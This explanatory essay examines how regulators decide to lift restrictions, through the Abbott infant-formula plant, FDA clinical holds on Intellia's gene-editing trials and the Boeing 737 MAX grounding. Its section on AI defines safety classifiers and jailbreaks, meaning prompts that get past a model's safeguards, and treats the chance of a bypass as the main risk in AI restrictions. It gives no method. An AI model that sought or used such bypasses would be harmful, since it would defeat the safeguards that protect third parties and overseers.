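# How Regulators Decide That New Safeguards Justify Lifting a Restriction

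## What it means to lift a restriction, and the two ways to get it wrong

A regulator that stops a drug trial, grounds an aircraft or shuts a factory usually has to decide later whether the activity may resume. In May 2022 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agreed terms for restarting production at a factory in Sturgis, Michigan, where Abbott made powdered infant formula. Inspectors had found *Cronobacter sakazakii*, a bacterium that can kill infants, in the factory. A federal court barred Abbott from making the powder there until it had met a list of conditions. The company restarted production in June, at first making only special formulas for infants with allergies or metabolic disorders.

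The Abbott case illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. A restriction is an official order that stops or limits a product, an activity, a person or an organisation. Abbott had stopped production on its own in February, as the FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, told the Senate in *Infant Formula Crisis* (2022). The restriction began later, with the Justice Department's *Consent Decree of Permanent Injunction* (2022). A consent decree is a settlement that a court turns into an order. This one also contained the exit conditions, meaning what the regulator says must be true before the restriction ends.

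A safeguard is a measure added to reduce the risk that led to the restriction. At Sturgis the safeguards included a checked procedure for drying equipment after cleaning, regular swabs of the factory's surfaces, and tests of the powder. Verification means that someone other than the restricted party checks that the safeguard exists and works. Abbott had to hire an outside expert to do this. The expert could have no financial ties to Abbott beyond the fee, with a wide exception for any other consulting or testing work for its nutrition business.

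A regulator can lift a restriction fully, or partially for only some users, uses or places. Abbott got a partial lifting first, on easier terms. To make special formulas, it had to clean and dry the equipment, test the surroundings for pathogens and send the FDA an expert's report before starting. To make ordinary formula, it also needed the expert to inspect the whole plant and certify that Abbott had corrected every deficiency on the FDA's list, and the FDA had to agree in writing to its sanitation, monitoring and training plans. Similac, Abbott's best-known brand, therefore had to wait when the plant restarted, according to CBS News' *Abbott, baby formula company whose plant shutdown led to shortage, restarting production*.

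The remaining risk is the danger that persists with the safeguard in place. It is seldom zero. Califf pointed out, for example, that tests of finished powder are unlikely to catch low levels of contamination. Reimposition means putting a lifted restriction back. Under the decree, the FDA could order Abbott to stop again by written notice if an inspection, a sample or "any other information" showed that the company had fallen short.

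Under most FDA consent decrees, the company may not operate "unless and until" an independent expert finds full compliance and the FDA accepts the finding, according to the Food and Drug Law Institute's *Deconstructing the Consent Decree* (2020). Exit conditions can be much vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of AI companies' safety policies, quotes one developer's promise to pause work until "mitigation practices evolve to meet the risk". The reviewers gave it a low mark, partly because it lacked clear thresholds for pausing. Without a threshold, nobody can tell when such a pause should end either.

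### Why restrictions end

A regulator may end a restriction because the danger has fallen, because the restriction was a mistake from the start, or because its priorities have changed. Only the first reason requires a judgement about safeguards.

US sanctions procedure separates that claim from a claim of mistake. Under the rule that FindLaw reproduces, a person on a sanctions list may ask the government to reconsider the listing, or may argue that the circumstances behind it "no longer apply". Someone listed through mistaken identity does not need to offer a safeguard. The rules on debarment, the US government's ban on dealing with people and firms it judges irresponsible, put both kinds of ground in one list. In the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, a reversed conviction and a genuine change of management are both reasons to end a debarment early.

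The FDA eased restrictions during the formula shortage because the shortage changed its priorities, not because of a new safeguard. While the Sturgis plant was idle, the agency chose case by case not to enforce certain formula requirements and let minor labelling faults pass. Public explanations can make the reasons for lifting a restriction unclear. When the US government lifted its export controls on two Anthropic AI models in June 2026, the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* pointed to added safeguards, while Fortune (2026) reported that the commerce secretary spoke of "alignment" with American interests.

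### What went wrong, and what would prove it fixed

Proving that a faulty product has been fixed is a technical task. Someone finds the fault, changes the design or the process, and tests the result, as Boeing had to do with the 737 MAX airliner.

Tests of that kind are much less conclusive when the problem is an organisation's conduct. FDA's *The Use of Clinical Holds Following Clinical Investigator Misconduct* (2002), a draft guidance, covers drug trials in which the investigator seriously broke the rules or submitted false information. New good results from the same investigator would not help, because the doubt is about the person reporting them. The debarment rules suggest what regulators can consider instead: whether the firm fully investigated the wrongdoing, whether its leaders tolerated it, whether it disciplined those responsible, and whether it has had enough time to remove the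 causes. Much of this becomes clear only over months or years.

Sometimes a regulator imposes a restriction because it does not know enough about the risk. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010) defines a clinical hold as an FDA order to delay a proposed drug trial or suspend a running one. The FDA can issue a hold solely because an application has too little information to assess the risk to patients. There may then be nothing to fix, but the company still has to produce the missing data, which may show that the drug was acceptable all along or that the worry was justified.

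Sturgis involved all of these. Engineers could repair the cracked spray dryers and water leaks. But Califf said the FDA had also lost confidence in Abbott's safety culture, so the decree required outside audits for more than four years after full production resumed. Nobody knew whether the factory had caused the illnesses. Swabs from the plant yielded five strains of the bacterium, but none matched the samples from the only two sick infants for whom samples existed. The FDA went ahead without an answer, and it is hard to see what else it could have done.

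### Too early or too late

A regulator can lift a restriction too early, while the danger is still too high, or too late, after the safeguard has made the activity safe enough. (The statisticians' labels are best avoided here. Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Error with Endogenous Agendas*, call approving a bad product a type I error, and other writers call the same thing type II.)

Reopening Sturgis too early would have put infants at risk. Four had gone to hospital with *Cronobacter* infections after consuming formula from the plant, and the infection may have contributed to two deaths. Keeping the plant closed also harmed families. The share of formula products in stock in American shops fell from 89–90 per cent before the recall to about 79 per cent in mid-May, and Sturgis was the only site where Abbott made metabolic formulas for which some infants had no safe substitute. Abbott lost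 production too, but the delay hurt families more.

A simple rule puts both errors on one scale. Lift the restriction when

p × H < C

where p is the probability that the safeguard fails, H is the harm if it does, and C is the cost of keeping the restriction, all measured over the same period. Judge Learned Hand made much the same comparison for negligence in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a case about a sunken barge: an owner is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of an accident times the damage. In the lifting decision, the restriction itself is the precaution.

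Suppose that keeping a hypothetical factory shut for another year would cost the company and its customers $40 million, while reopening it would cause $1 billion of harm if the safeguard failed. The break-even probability of failure is 40 divided by 1,000, or 4 per cent. An inspector should reopen the factory if she puts the chance of failure at 2 per cent, which means $20 million of expected harm, but not if she puts it at 6 per cent, which means $60 million. Now suppose that one product line accounts for only a tenth of the possible harm, $100 million, but $25 million of the cost of closure, because its customers have no substitute. The break-even probability for that line alone is 25 per cent. This is roughly the case for letting Abbott make its special formulas first and with less proof.

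Safeguards can lower the severity of a harm (H) instead of its probability (p). In January 2026 Intellia Therapeutics announced that the FDA had released one of its gene-editing trials after the company agreed to monitor patients' livers more closely. The agency had frozen two trials when a patient developed life-threatening liver problems, and it later released the other on similar terms, according to BioSpace's *Intellia's CRISPR Gene Therapy Free To Move Forward* (2026). Monitoring does not prevent the injury, but it may help doctors catch it sooner.

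The rule leaves out a good deal. First, the regulator does not know the value of p. In the invented case, the decision depends on whether p is 2 per cent or 6, and a few months of clean test results could not tell those apart.

Regulators also tend to weigh the two errors unequally. In *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) argue that the FDA gives too much weight to harm from drugs it approves compared with harm from withholding drugs, partly because it wants to avoid blame. They express this as a weight on deaths that a drug causes. At a weight of 1.5, a drug that kills 10 patients in 100 must save 15 to be worth taking. They would set the weight at 1. In the invented factory example, an official who gives the harm from reopening more than double weight will keep the factory closed even at a 2 per cent chance of failure.

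Whether that is a bias depends partly on who gets hurt. A dying patient can be harmed by either error, approving a useless drug or withholding a useful one, and may reasonably accept long odds. The Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), a free-market advocacy group, quotes an analysis by Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, according to which the usual 2.5 per cent tolerance for approving an ineffective drug should rise to 27.9 per cent for pancreatic cancer. The argument is much weaker where the harm falls on third parties, such as people on the ground beneath an aircraft or the victims of a cyberattack planned with an AI model, who get little from the activity and have not agreed to the risk. Adding their losses to a company's lost sales treats the two as interchangeable, and giving the harm extra weight is one defensible way to avoid that.

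The rule also leaves out what the regulator could learn by waiting. Suppose the inspector's 2 per cent is an average of two possibilities. There is an 80 per cent chance that the safeguard is sound and fails with probability 0.5 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance that it is poor and fails with probability 8 per cent. Reopening now carries an expected harm of $20 million. If a test could show whether the safeguard was sound, the regulator would reopen if it was, at an expected harm of $5 million, and stay closed if it wasn't, at a cost of $40 million. The expected loss would then be $12 million, so the test is worth up to $8 million in delay costs, even though the simple rule already supports reopening.

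Regulators can also learn by allowing use instead of waiting. Viscusi and Zeckhauser point out that people often discover a drug's risks only once it is in use. They conclude that a regulator choosing between two risks of the same expected size should prefer the uncertain one, since experience may show it to be small. That advice holds only if the regulator can quickly reverse the decision when the risk turns out to be large.

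### Who has to prove what

The side with the burden of proof must produce the evidence, and it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The standard of proof is how convincing that evidence must be. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court said the standard serves to "allocate the risk of error" between the two sides. Ordinary disputes over money use the preponderance of the evidence (more likely true than not), so both sides run about the same risk. Criminal cases require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, which puts almost the whole risk on the state. The Court chose a middle standard, clear and convincing evidence, for confining someone to a mental hospital indefinitely, because wrongful confinement harms the person more than a failure to confine harms the state.

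The same reasoning applies to lifting a restriction. With a break-even probability of 4 per cent, the regulator of the invented factory must be 96 per cent sure the safeguard will hold, so "more likely than not" would be far too weak a standard. For the product line without substitutes, 75 per cent would be enough.

The government usually bears the burden of proof first. In US debarment, an official can suspend a firm on "adequate evidence", meaning enough to support a reasonable belief, if the public interest requires immediate action. To debar the firm, the agency must prove a cause for debarment by a preponderance of the evidence. The firm must then demonstrate "to the satisfaction of the debarring official" that it is now responsible and that debarment is unnecessary.

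There are decent reasons for the move. The restricted party knows its factory or product better than the regulator does and gains from reopening, so it is fair for that party to pay for the proof, as Abbott paid for its expert. Also, once the agency has established a danger, an inconclusive test gives no reason to think the danger has gone. Under the Abbott decree, the FDA's silence could never count as permission.

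When a restricted party must prove that it is safe, it may be safe but unable to prove it. Carpenter and Ting studied first approvals of drugs, not returns to the market, but their result probably applies here to some degree. They predict that when testing is short, wrongful rejections fall mainly on small firms, for which experiments cost more, and wrongful approvals go mainly to large firms. Long testing reverses the pattern. Some rules limit the harm to restricted parties. If Abbott asked to restart after a contaminated batch, the FDA had fifteen business days to reply, could take fifteen more, and had to explain a refusal. A debarment should generally last no more than three years, and the agency cannot extend it on the original facts alone. Putting the burden of proof on the restricted party is hardest to justify after an emergency order, when the government has shown only grounds for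 suspicion and the party must in effect disprove them.

### The terms for AI

An AI model is a trained system that produces text, code or other output in response to a user's request, or prompt. The usual safeguard is a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks prompts or the model's answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. A bypass, or jailbreak, is a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. For many AI restrictions, p is mostly the chance that somebody finds a bypass and uses it. This is harder to estimate than the chance of contamination in a factory, because people search for bypasses on purpose and share them.

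After a regulator lifts a restriction, the new safeguard may still block harmless requests, such as a nurse's question about a dangerous dose. Developers can often make a classifier stricter by accepting more of these false positives, so part of the restriction's burden remains. A regulator can also partly lift a restriction through trusted access, which gives a capability only to vetted users. Open weights are model parameters, the numbers set by training, that anyone can download. The developer cannot withdraw them once they are published, so a regulator that allows their release too early has no working way to reimpose the restriction.

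## Stating what must change before a restriction can end: FDA clinical holds

A company cannot show that it has fixed a problem until it knows what the regulator wants fixed. Clinical holds, the FDA's orders delaying or suspending drug trials, are a good place to see how a regulator sets exit conditions, because the agency has published the manuals its own staff must follow. (The US government published no exit conditions for the two Anthropic models it restricted in June 2026.)

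Before testing a new drug on people in the United States, a trial's sponsor, usually a company, must send the FDA an investigational new drug application (IND). Trials under the IND can begin 30 days later unless the FDA imposes a hold. The FDA's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research handles applications for most medicines, and its Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research handles those for products such as gene therapies. The two centers' manuals differ on some points that matter to sponsors.

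### From the first objection to the hold letter

The regulation, in the eCFR, gives the FDA five grounds for holding a Phase 1 trial, the earliest kind in humans. The FDA can hold the trial if it exposes people to an unreasonable and significant risk, if the investigators are not qualified, if the brochure for investigators is misleading or incomplete, or if the investigational new drug application (IND) has too little information to assess the risk. It can also hold a trial for a life-threatening disease that excludes men or women only because the drug might harm their fertility or future children. The larger Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials can be held on the same grounds, or because their design clearly cannot meet their aims.

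A sponsor can fix most of these problems, for example by replacing an investigator, correcting a brochure or running a missing animal study. If a trial lacks adequate controls, the FDA may also put it on hold because another drug for the same patients has shown a better balance of benefit and risk, or because the trial is drawing patients away from a better-designed one. The sponsor could not resolve either of these problems by adding safeguards.

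A full hold stops every trial under the IND, while a partial hold stops only some of them, or part of one. If a held trial is already running, the sponsor must stop recruiting. Patients on the drug should normally stop taking it, unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety.

Unless patients face an immediate and serious risk, the FDA must try to resolve the problem with the sponsor before imposing a hold. Discussion resolves most potential holds, particularly those over weak patient monitoring, according to the FDA's *Submitting and Reviewing Complete Responses to Clinical Holds* (2000), a guidance for companies. Under the FDA's *Administrative Processing of Clinical Holds for Investigational New Drug Applications* (2026), biologics staff try to send their requests by day 21 of the 30-day review so that the sponsor has time to answer.

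If discussion fails, the FDA can impose the hold by telephone, and then has 30 days to explain it in writing. The regulation requires the explanation to give only the basis for the hold, while the requirement to state what must change before the hold can end comes from the agency's manuals. Under the FDA's *IND Clinical Holds* (2018), which covers the drug centre, the letter must also give "the steps the sponsor must take to address the issues". This protection is weaker than it looks because an agency can rewrite a manual far more easily than a regulation.

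The FDA must label any other comments separately as "nonhold issues". Otherwise, a company could not tell which of the reviewers' suggestions it had to accept before restarting the trial.

The drug centre has not revised its manual since February 2018, and that version is still the one on the FDA's *Phase 1 IND Procedures and Policies* list, which has entries as recent as May 2026. The biologics centre issued the eleventh version of its manual in January 2026. That version drops a step in which staff notified senior leaders of holds, and adds instructions for cases in which the sponsor cannot learn exactly what is wrong. An IND may rely on a master file, a confidential dossier that another company keeps with the FDA. If the fault lies in that file, the agency tells the sponsor only the general subject of the problem and sends the details to the file's owner. The sponsor must get the owner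 to respond, and then send the FDA a signed letter from the owner confirming that it has done so.

### What counts as a complete response

The FDA's review clock starts when the sponsor answers the hold letter with a "complete response". The drug centre considers a response complete if it addresses every deficiency in the letter, even if it does not resolve them.

Suppose a letter to a sponsor lists an unexplained impurity, a missing animal study and an inadequate plan for monitoring patients' hearts. The sponsor identifies the impurity, rewrites the plan and submits the study, which shows damage at a dose close to the one planned for humans. The response covers every point, so it is complete and the FDA must decide whether to lift the hold, but it will probably keep the hold in place. If the sponsor had left out the animal study, the response would have been incomplete. The drug centre would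 have had 14 days to tell the sponsor, and the deadline for a decision would not have started.

If a "complete" response had to resolve the issues behind the hold, reviewers who were not persuaded could call it incomplete and never have to issue a refusal with reasons. The sponsor would not know whether it had left out a document or failed to persuade the reviewers.

The biologics centre has more room to do this. Under its manual, a response is complete when the centre judges it adequate for a decision, and staff have 30 days, rather than 14, to reject an incomplete one. A sponsor could therefore answer every point and learn a month later that the review clock had never started. The stricter test is reasonable because a one-line answer can address a deficiency without giving reviewers anything to assess, but it also gives the agency more control over its own deadline.

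Once the FDA has a complete response, it must reply in writing within 30 days, a limit that Congress set in 1997. It can lift the hold, or turn a full hold into a partial one by letting trials proceed under specific restrictions, much as some withdrawn drugs have returned to the market under controlled distribution. It can also continue the hold if the response leaves a deficiency unresolved or reveals a new one. If the sponsor sends more data during the 30 days, the reviewers may consider it in the time left or start a new 30-day period.

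The director of the responsible division makes the decision and signs the letter, and in the drug centre nobody more junior may do so. The reviewers first write a recommendation, and their team leader records whether he or she agrees. A team leader who disagrees must explain why in a separate memorandum, so that the director, and anyone who later investigates a bad decision, can read both arguments. The biologics manual provides only for a review memo with a supervisor's agreement.

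The sponsor runs the studies and writes the plans, and FDA staff judge them by reviewing documents. The hold procedure does not require an outside expert of the kind Abbott had to hire.

Under the regulation, a trial may resume when the sponsor corrects the listed deficiencies or "otherwise satisfies the agency" that it can proceed. A sponsor may therefore show that a concern was mistaken, or change the trial so that the deficiency no longer endangers anyone. This flexibility is useful because nobody drafting a hold letter can foresee every good answer. But no number or test defines satisfaction, and the agency can raise new deficiencies after reading the response, so a sponsor that carries out every step in the letter still has no guarantee that the hold will be lifted.

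### Intellia's two trials

A sponsor can satisfy the FDA without changing its drug. In 2026, the agency lifted its holds on Intellia's gene-editing trials after the company agreed to closer liver monitoring. The treatment, nexiguran ziclumeran (nex-z), disables the gene for transthyretin, a protein that in some people misfolds and builds up in the heart and nerves. Because the edit is permanent, doctors cannot withdraw the treatment if it causes harm. They can only select patients more carefully or respond faster when something goes wrong.

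In October 2025 a man in his eighties developed a life-threatening (grade 4) rise in liver enzymes after receiving nex-z. His bilirubin, a waste product that the liver clears, also rose. Doctors treat the combination as a warning of severe liver injury from a drug. AABB's *FDA Places Clinical Hold on Intellia's Gene Therapy Trials Following Patient Hospitalization* (2025) reported that the event met the pausing criteria in Intellia's trial protocols. Intellia paused dosing on its own initiative, and the FDA imposed holds on both trials on 29 October.

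Earlier signs included a marked rise in a patient's liver enzymes in 2022, which recovered without intervention, and another life-threatening case that Intellia reported in May 2025, according to BioSpace. Stock analysts called the May 2025 case a "non-concern".

The patient was in MAGNITUDE, a trial for people with heart disease caused by the protein. Its sister trial, MAGNITUDE-2, was for people with an inherited disease, caused by the same protein, that damages nerves. The FDA lifted the hold on MAGNITUDE-2 first.

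| | MAGNITUDE-2 | MAGNITUDE |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Inherited nerve disease | Heart disease, more common in the elderly |
| Enrolled at the time of the hold | 47 | More than 650 |
| Planned enrolment | 50, then 60 | 1,200 |
| Release of the hold | Late January 2026, after about three months | Early March 2026, after about four months |
| Monitoring | More liver tests | More liver tests |
| Treatment of early liver reactions | None announced | Short course of steroids |
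| Exclusions | Steps to avoid treating patients at risk, according to analysts | Certain liver abnormalities, recent cardiovascular instability, very weak hearts |

*FDA releases hold on second of Intellia's ATTR-CM gene therapy trials* (Beaney, 2026) reports the safeguards for MAGNITUDE. A "very weak" heart here means one with an ejection fraction below 25 per cent, so the main chamber pumps out less than a quarter of its blood with each beat, compared with more than half in a healthy person.

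The risk to patients probably explains most of the difference in timing. Fierce Biotech's *After patient death, FDA lifts hold on 1 of 2 late-stage trials* suggested that the FDA was looking harder at MAGNITUDE because its patients were older and far more numerous. The trials differed even more in how many people they still had to enrol, with 13 left for MAGNITUDE-2 under its new target and about 550 for MAGNITUDE. If the safeguards failed, many more people could be hurt in MAGNITUDE, so it was reasonable for the FDA to want more from Intellia before lifting that trial's hold.

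The exclusions go further than monitoring because they keep the frailest patients from receiving the drug. But those patients lose a chance at treatment, and researchers will learn less about how nex-z would affect people like them. Fierce Biotech also listed the larger enrolment in MAGNITUDE-2 among the measures to reduce risk. Larger enrolment should yield more safety data, but it is hard to accept as a safeguard because it exposes more people to the drug.

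The FDA lifted the holds on both trials based on a plan, before anyone could know whether it would work. The trials may not show whether it does. Intellia estimated that about 450 people had received nex-z by the time of the hold. If both of the 2025 cases were among them, the rate was roughly 1 in 225. At that rate, even if the safeguards achieved nothing, there would be a 37 per cent chance of seeing no case among the next 225 people treated. Lowering that chance to 5 per cent would take about 670 patients treated without a case, which is more than MAGNITUDE still had to enrol.

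Intellia's account of the patient's death became more specific while the holds were in force. He died within days of the liver reaction, and the chief executive, John Leonard, at first attributed the death to "complicating comorbidities". By late January Fierce Biotech gave septic shock as the reported cause. According to Beaney, Leonard told an investment conference in early 2026 that an investigation had traced the death to an infection and found no connection with the liver event.

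This helped Intellia less than it might seem, because the company still thought that nex-z had probably caused the liver injury that led to the hold. The account of the death also comes from the company, and a man with a badly injured liver may be less able to survive an infection.

### How common holds are, and how long they last

Most new trials start without a hold. In fiscal year 2013 the drug centre received 1,410 new INDs and put 125 of them, or 8.9 per cent, on hold in the first 30 days. More than half of the held INDs became active within a year. The most common reasons for a hold were problems with manufacturing and product quality, followed by clinical problems and toxicity in animals.

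The rate of clinical holds depends on the regulator's habits as well as on the drugs. At the biologics centre, it fell from 26 per cent in fiscal year 2021 to 8.4 per cent by the third quarter of fiscal year 2024. RAPS's *FDA official offers insights on clinical holds, use of AI at CBER* (2024) reports that Christopher Joneckis, a senior official at the centre, attributed the fall to new procedures for imposing holds, better training and earlier meetings with sponsors. Unless the applications improved enormously in those three years, many of the earlier holds must have concerned things that a conversation could have settled. Two members of Congress had complained of this in March 2023.

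By contrast, holds at the drug centre rose from 198 in 2012 to 380 in fiscal year 2022, of which 259 were full and 121 partial, according to Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023). Raw counts are a poor measure of strictness because the number of trials also changes.

Evidence on how long holds last is much poorer. Snyder, De Alwis and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical Holds in Early Oncology Drug Development*, found 39 publicly disclosed holds on cancer drugs between 2016 and 2021. The 29 holds for toxicity took a median of 74 days to resolve, and the seven for manufacturing problems took a median of 108 days. The other three had different causes.

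The manufacturing holds took longer to resolve than the toxicity holds, possibly because a sponsor can answer a toxicity hold by redesigning the trial, as Intellia did, whereas a manufacturing fault may require new batches and months of testing. But seven cases are too few to put much weight on the difference.

The sample is also small and probably unusual. It covers 39 cancer holds over six years, while the drug centre alone imposed 380 holds of all kinds in a single year. Companies with shareholders have more reason to announce that the FDA has stopped a closely watched trial than to announce a paperwork problem in a trial that has not begun. That may be why toxicity dominates the disclosed holds, while manufacturing was the most common reason for holds on new INDs in 2013. The sample probably also leaves out private firms and drugs that their sponsors quietly dropped. The typical hold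 could therefore be longer or shorter than 74 days.

Company announcements are also a poor guide to the FDA's reasons. Snyder and colleagues found that small and medium-sized companies lost a median of 15 per cent of their market value after a toxicity hold, which gives them a strong motive to play down the problem. Research on other FDA decisions suggests that companies act on such motives. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* examined 103 letters in which the agency declined to review an application, and found that companies disclosed a reason for only 11. A 2015 FDA analysis found that companies often left out the agency's concerns after it rejected their drugs, according to BioSpace's *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*. Neither study covered holds, but the incentive is much the same, and most of what outsiders know about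 Intellia's exit conditions comes from the company itself.

### Do deadlines lead to worse decisions?

The 30-day limit protects sponsors from waiting indefinitely, but it could push officials into deciding before they are ready. The FDA aims to answer 90 per cent of complete responses on time. Of the 288 it received in fiscal year 2024, it answered 263 (91 per cent) on time, according to its *Performance Report to Congress*. The preliminary figure for 2025 was 89 per cent.

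The best-known evidence that such deadlines do harm comes from the approval of new drugs. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA fees, and in return the agency has aimed to decide on their applications by set dates. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that approvals bunched in the weeks before the deadline. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times.

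Compared with the comparison drugs, those approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label. They also had 3.3 times the odds of the manufacturer discontinuing at least one dosage form. The withdrawal estimate is very imprecise because withdrawals are rare, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 27.8.

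FDA staff disputed the data in a letter to the journal, arguing that the agency's records did not support the finding. The authors replied with a corrected analysis and stood by their main conclusion. Even if the association is real, haste may not be the only cause. Reviewers probably approve easy applications early, so the drugs still waiting near the deadline would tend to be riskier even if nobody hurried.

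The finding applies only partly to clinical holds. FDA officials have 30 days to review a response to a hold, compared with six or ten months for most applications to market a new drug, so they may well be under greater time pressure. But a mistake usually does less harm. A trial exposes hundreds of people, whom doctors watch closely, and the FDA can stop it again by telephone, whereas an approved drug may reach millions before anyone notices a rare side effect.

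If the FDA misses its deadline for reviewing a sponsor's response to a hold, the hold stays in place, so an unsure reviewer can be late without endangering anyone. In the first review of a new IND, however, the trial can begin if the FDA misses the deadline. A hurried reviewer with doubts therefore has a strong reason to impose a hold, and the more likely mistake is to restrict too much. Marc Scheineson, a former FDA associate commissioner, told Pink Sheet that the agency may begin its questions on the 29th day, and that some trials never come off hold after several rounds of them. He is a lawyer in private practice and gave no figures, but the incentive he describes is plausible.

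In 2026 the FDA proposed a pilot scheme that might ease this problem. To reduce the need for holds, sponsors would prepare first-in-human trials with a qualified research institution and submit the application in parts. Reviewers could then raise more of their objections before the 30 days began.

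## Showing that a technical fix works: grounded aircraft

The FDA let Intellia's trials resume based on a plan that nobody could test beforehand. Aviation regulators can usually demand a test, because engineers can feed false data to an aircraft's computers in a simulator and see whether the safeguard works. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) eventually required Boeing to do this before the 737 MAX could fly again. But it had earlier accepted a weaker safeguard against the same fault, and a second aircraft then crashed.

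### The pilot procedure of November 2018

The MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, and Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward. In some unusual manoeuvres, such as the approach to a stall, their size and position make the control column feel lighter than US rules allow. Boeing corrected the feel with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) is too high, MCAS pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

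In the original design, MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor, so a false reading could make it push the nose down in normal flight. The pilot could interrupt it with a switch on the control wheel. But as the FAA (2020) explained in *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX*, MCAS would push the nose down again five seconds after the pilot released the switch, and would keep doing this for as long as the false reading lasted.

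Lion Air Flight 610 crashed shortly after take-off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A repair shop in Florida had supplied a sensor that read 21 degrees wrong, and nobody noticed the error when the sensor was installed, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the MAX.

On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive, a binding order to correct an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft. It required crews to follow a revised procedure if the stabiliser began to move on its own. The agency drew confidence from the same aircraft's previous flight, when another crew had met the same fault, switched off the motor that moves the stabiliser and landed safely. The FAA concluded that an average crew with no warning could do the same, although the evidence at that point came from only two crews, one of which had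 not coped with the fault.

The FAA meant the directive as a stopgap while Boeing rewrote the software. In late November a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that the rewrite would take "maybe six weeks-ish". The new software still wasn't ready on 10 March 2019, when Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed and killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after satellite data and wreckage had linked the two accidents.

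### An estimate of 15 more crashes

In December 2018, between the two crashes, FAA engineers predicted that if Boeing never changed MCAS, the fleet would have more than 15 fatal crashes in 30 years, killing over 2,900 people. They assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. Peter DeFazio, chairman of the House Transportation Committee, said "as many as 15" crashes when he made the analysis public a year later, but the committee wrote "more than 15" in its final report.

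That figure already included the expected benefit of the pilot procedure. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the engineers assumed 99 crews in 100 would follow the directive and react within 10 seconds. The predicted number of crashes rises in proportion to the share of crews who fail, so if 10 crews in 100 failed instead of one, the same method would predict about 150.

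Boeing already had evidence against the assumption. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing mentioned the episode in at least six internal documents, but could find no record of telling the FAA.

The estimate helps to explain why the FAA thought it could wait. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years is one crash for every 9,600 aircraft-years. In the four months between the directive and the second crash, the world fleet grew from about 240 aircraft to 387 and accumulated only about 100 aircraft-years. On those figures, the chance of another crash in that period was about 1 per cent, or somewhat higher if the fleet took years to reach 4,800. If half of all crews failed, the chance would be about 40 per cent. A single crash cannot settle which failure rate was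 closer to the truth, but it makes the assumption that 99 in 100 crews would respond correctly very hard to believe.

Stephen Dickson, who took over the FAA in 2019, told the House Transportation Committee that the agency had believed the directive was enough, according to AIAA's *FAA Administrator Dickson Testifies Before House Committee* (2019). He also said the FAA had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash. In later written answers, he said the agency had known about the false sensor reading and MCAS, and had already decided that Boeing must change the design. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, defended the reliance on pilots but said he did not know the details of the estimate, and the committee never found out which senior officials had seen it.

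HSToday reported that the Transportation Department's inspector general later found the FAA had broadly followed its own process for assessing risk after an accident. That is more worrying than a broken rule, because the process itself allowed a decision to depend on a guess about pilots. According to AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*, the same review found that the FAA's guidance was a decade old and lacked numerical data on human behaviour. A National Academies panel recommended independent peer review of such risk estimates, at least after serious incidents. The Columbian reported that the FAA had only one recognised expert in the risk-assessment method.

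### Matching each hazard to a required result

During the grounding, the FAA identified seven safety issues. For each, it stated a result the aircraft had to achieve, and Boeing proposed how to achieve it.

| Problem | Required result | Corrective action |
|---|---|---|
| One faulty sensor could trigger MCAS | A single false reading must not trigger it | Software compares both sensors |
| MCAS repeated its nose-down command | One command each time the angle of attack is high | MCAS resets only after the angle falls |
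| Repeated commands could overpower the control column | Pilots keep control using basic technique, even if MCAS acts wrongly | A limit on how far MCAS can move the stabiliser |
| Crews could not manage the failure | Safety must not depend on how quickly the crew acts | The software changes above, eight new or revised crew procedures, more training |
| The alert for disagreeing sensors worked only on aircraft with an optional gauge | A working alert on every MAX | New display software |
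| A rare computer fault could also move the stabiliser | Safety must not depend on how quickly the crew acts | Flight control computers check each other's commands |
| A badly calibrated sensor passed through repair and installation | Repair instructions must ensure correct calibration | An independent final check after repair, and a sensor test on each aircraft |

The new software stops MCAS from using the sensors if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. Boeing chose a threshold large enough to allow for normal differences between sensors on opposite sides of the fuselage, but small enough to block MCAS when one is wrong. The Lion Air sensor was off by 21 degrees, so the new software would have blocked MCAS. Engineers can test such a threshold by feeding in false readings, and they don't face an adversary searching for values that get past it, as they might when defending an AI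 model.

Comparing the two sensors would not help if both were wrong by a similar amount, but the limits on MCAS would reduce the harm. MCAS can now move the stabiliser by at most 2.5 degrees each time the angle of attack is high, even if the pilot interrupts it partway. It also stops before the stabiliser reaches a position where the pilots could no longer control the nose with the column alone. In the original design, each new command could add up to 2.5 degrees to the last. Boeing had judged repeated activation "no worse" than a single activation during development, according to a presentation it gave the FAA after the Lion Air crash. Once the FAA required a single command, Boeing could no longer rely on that judgement.

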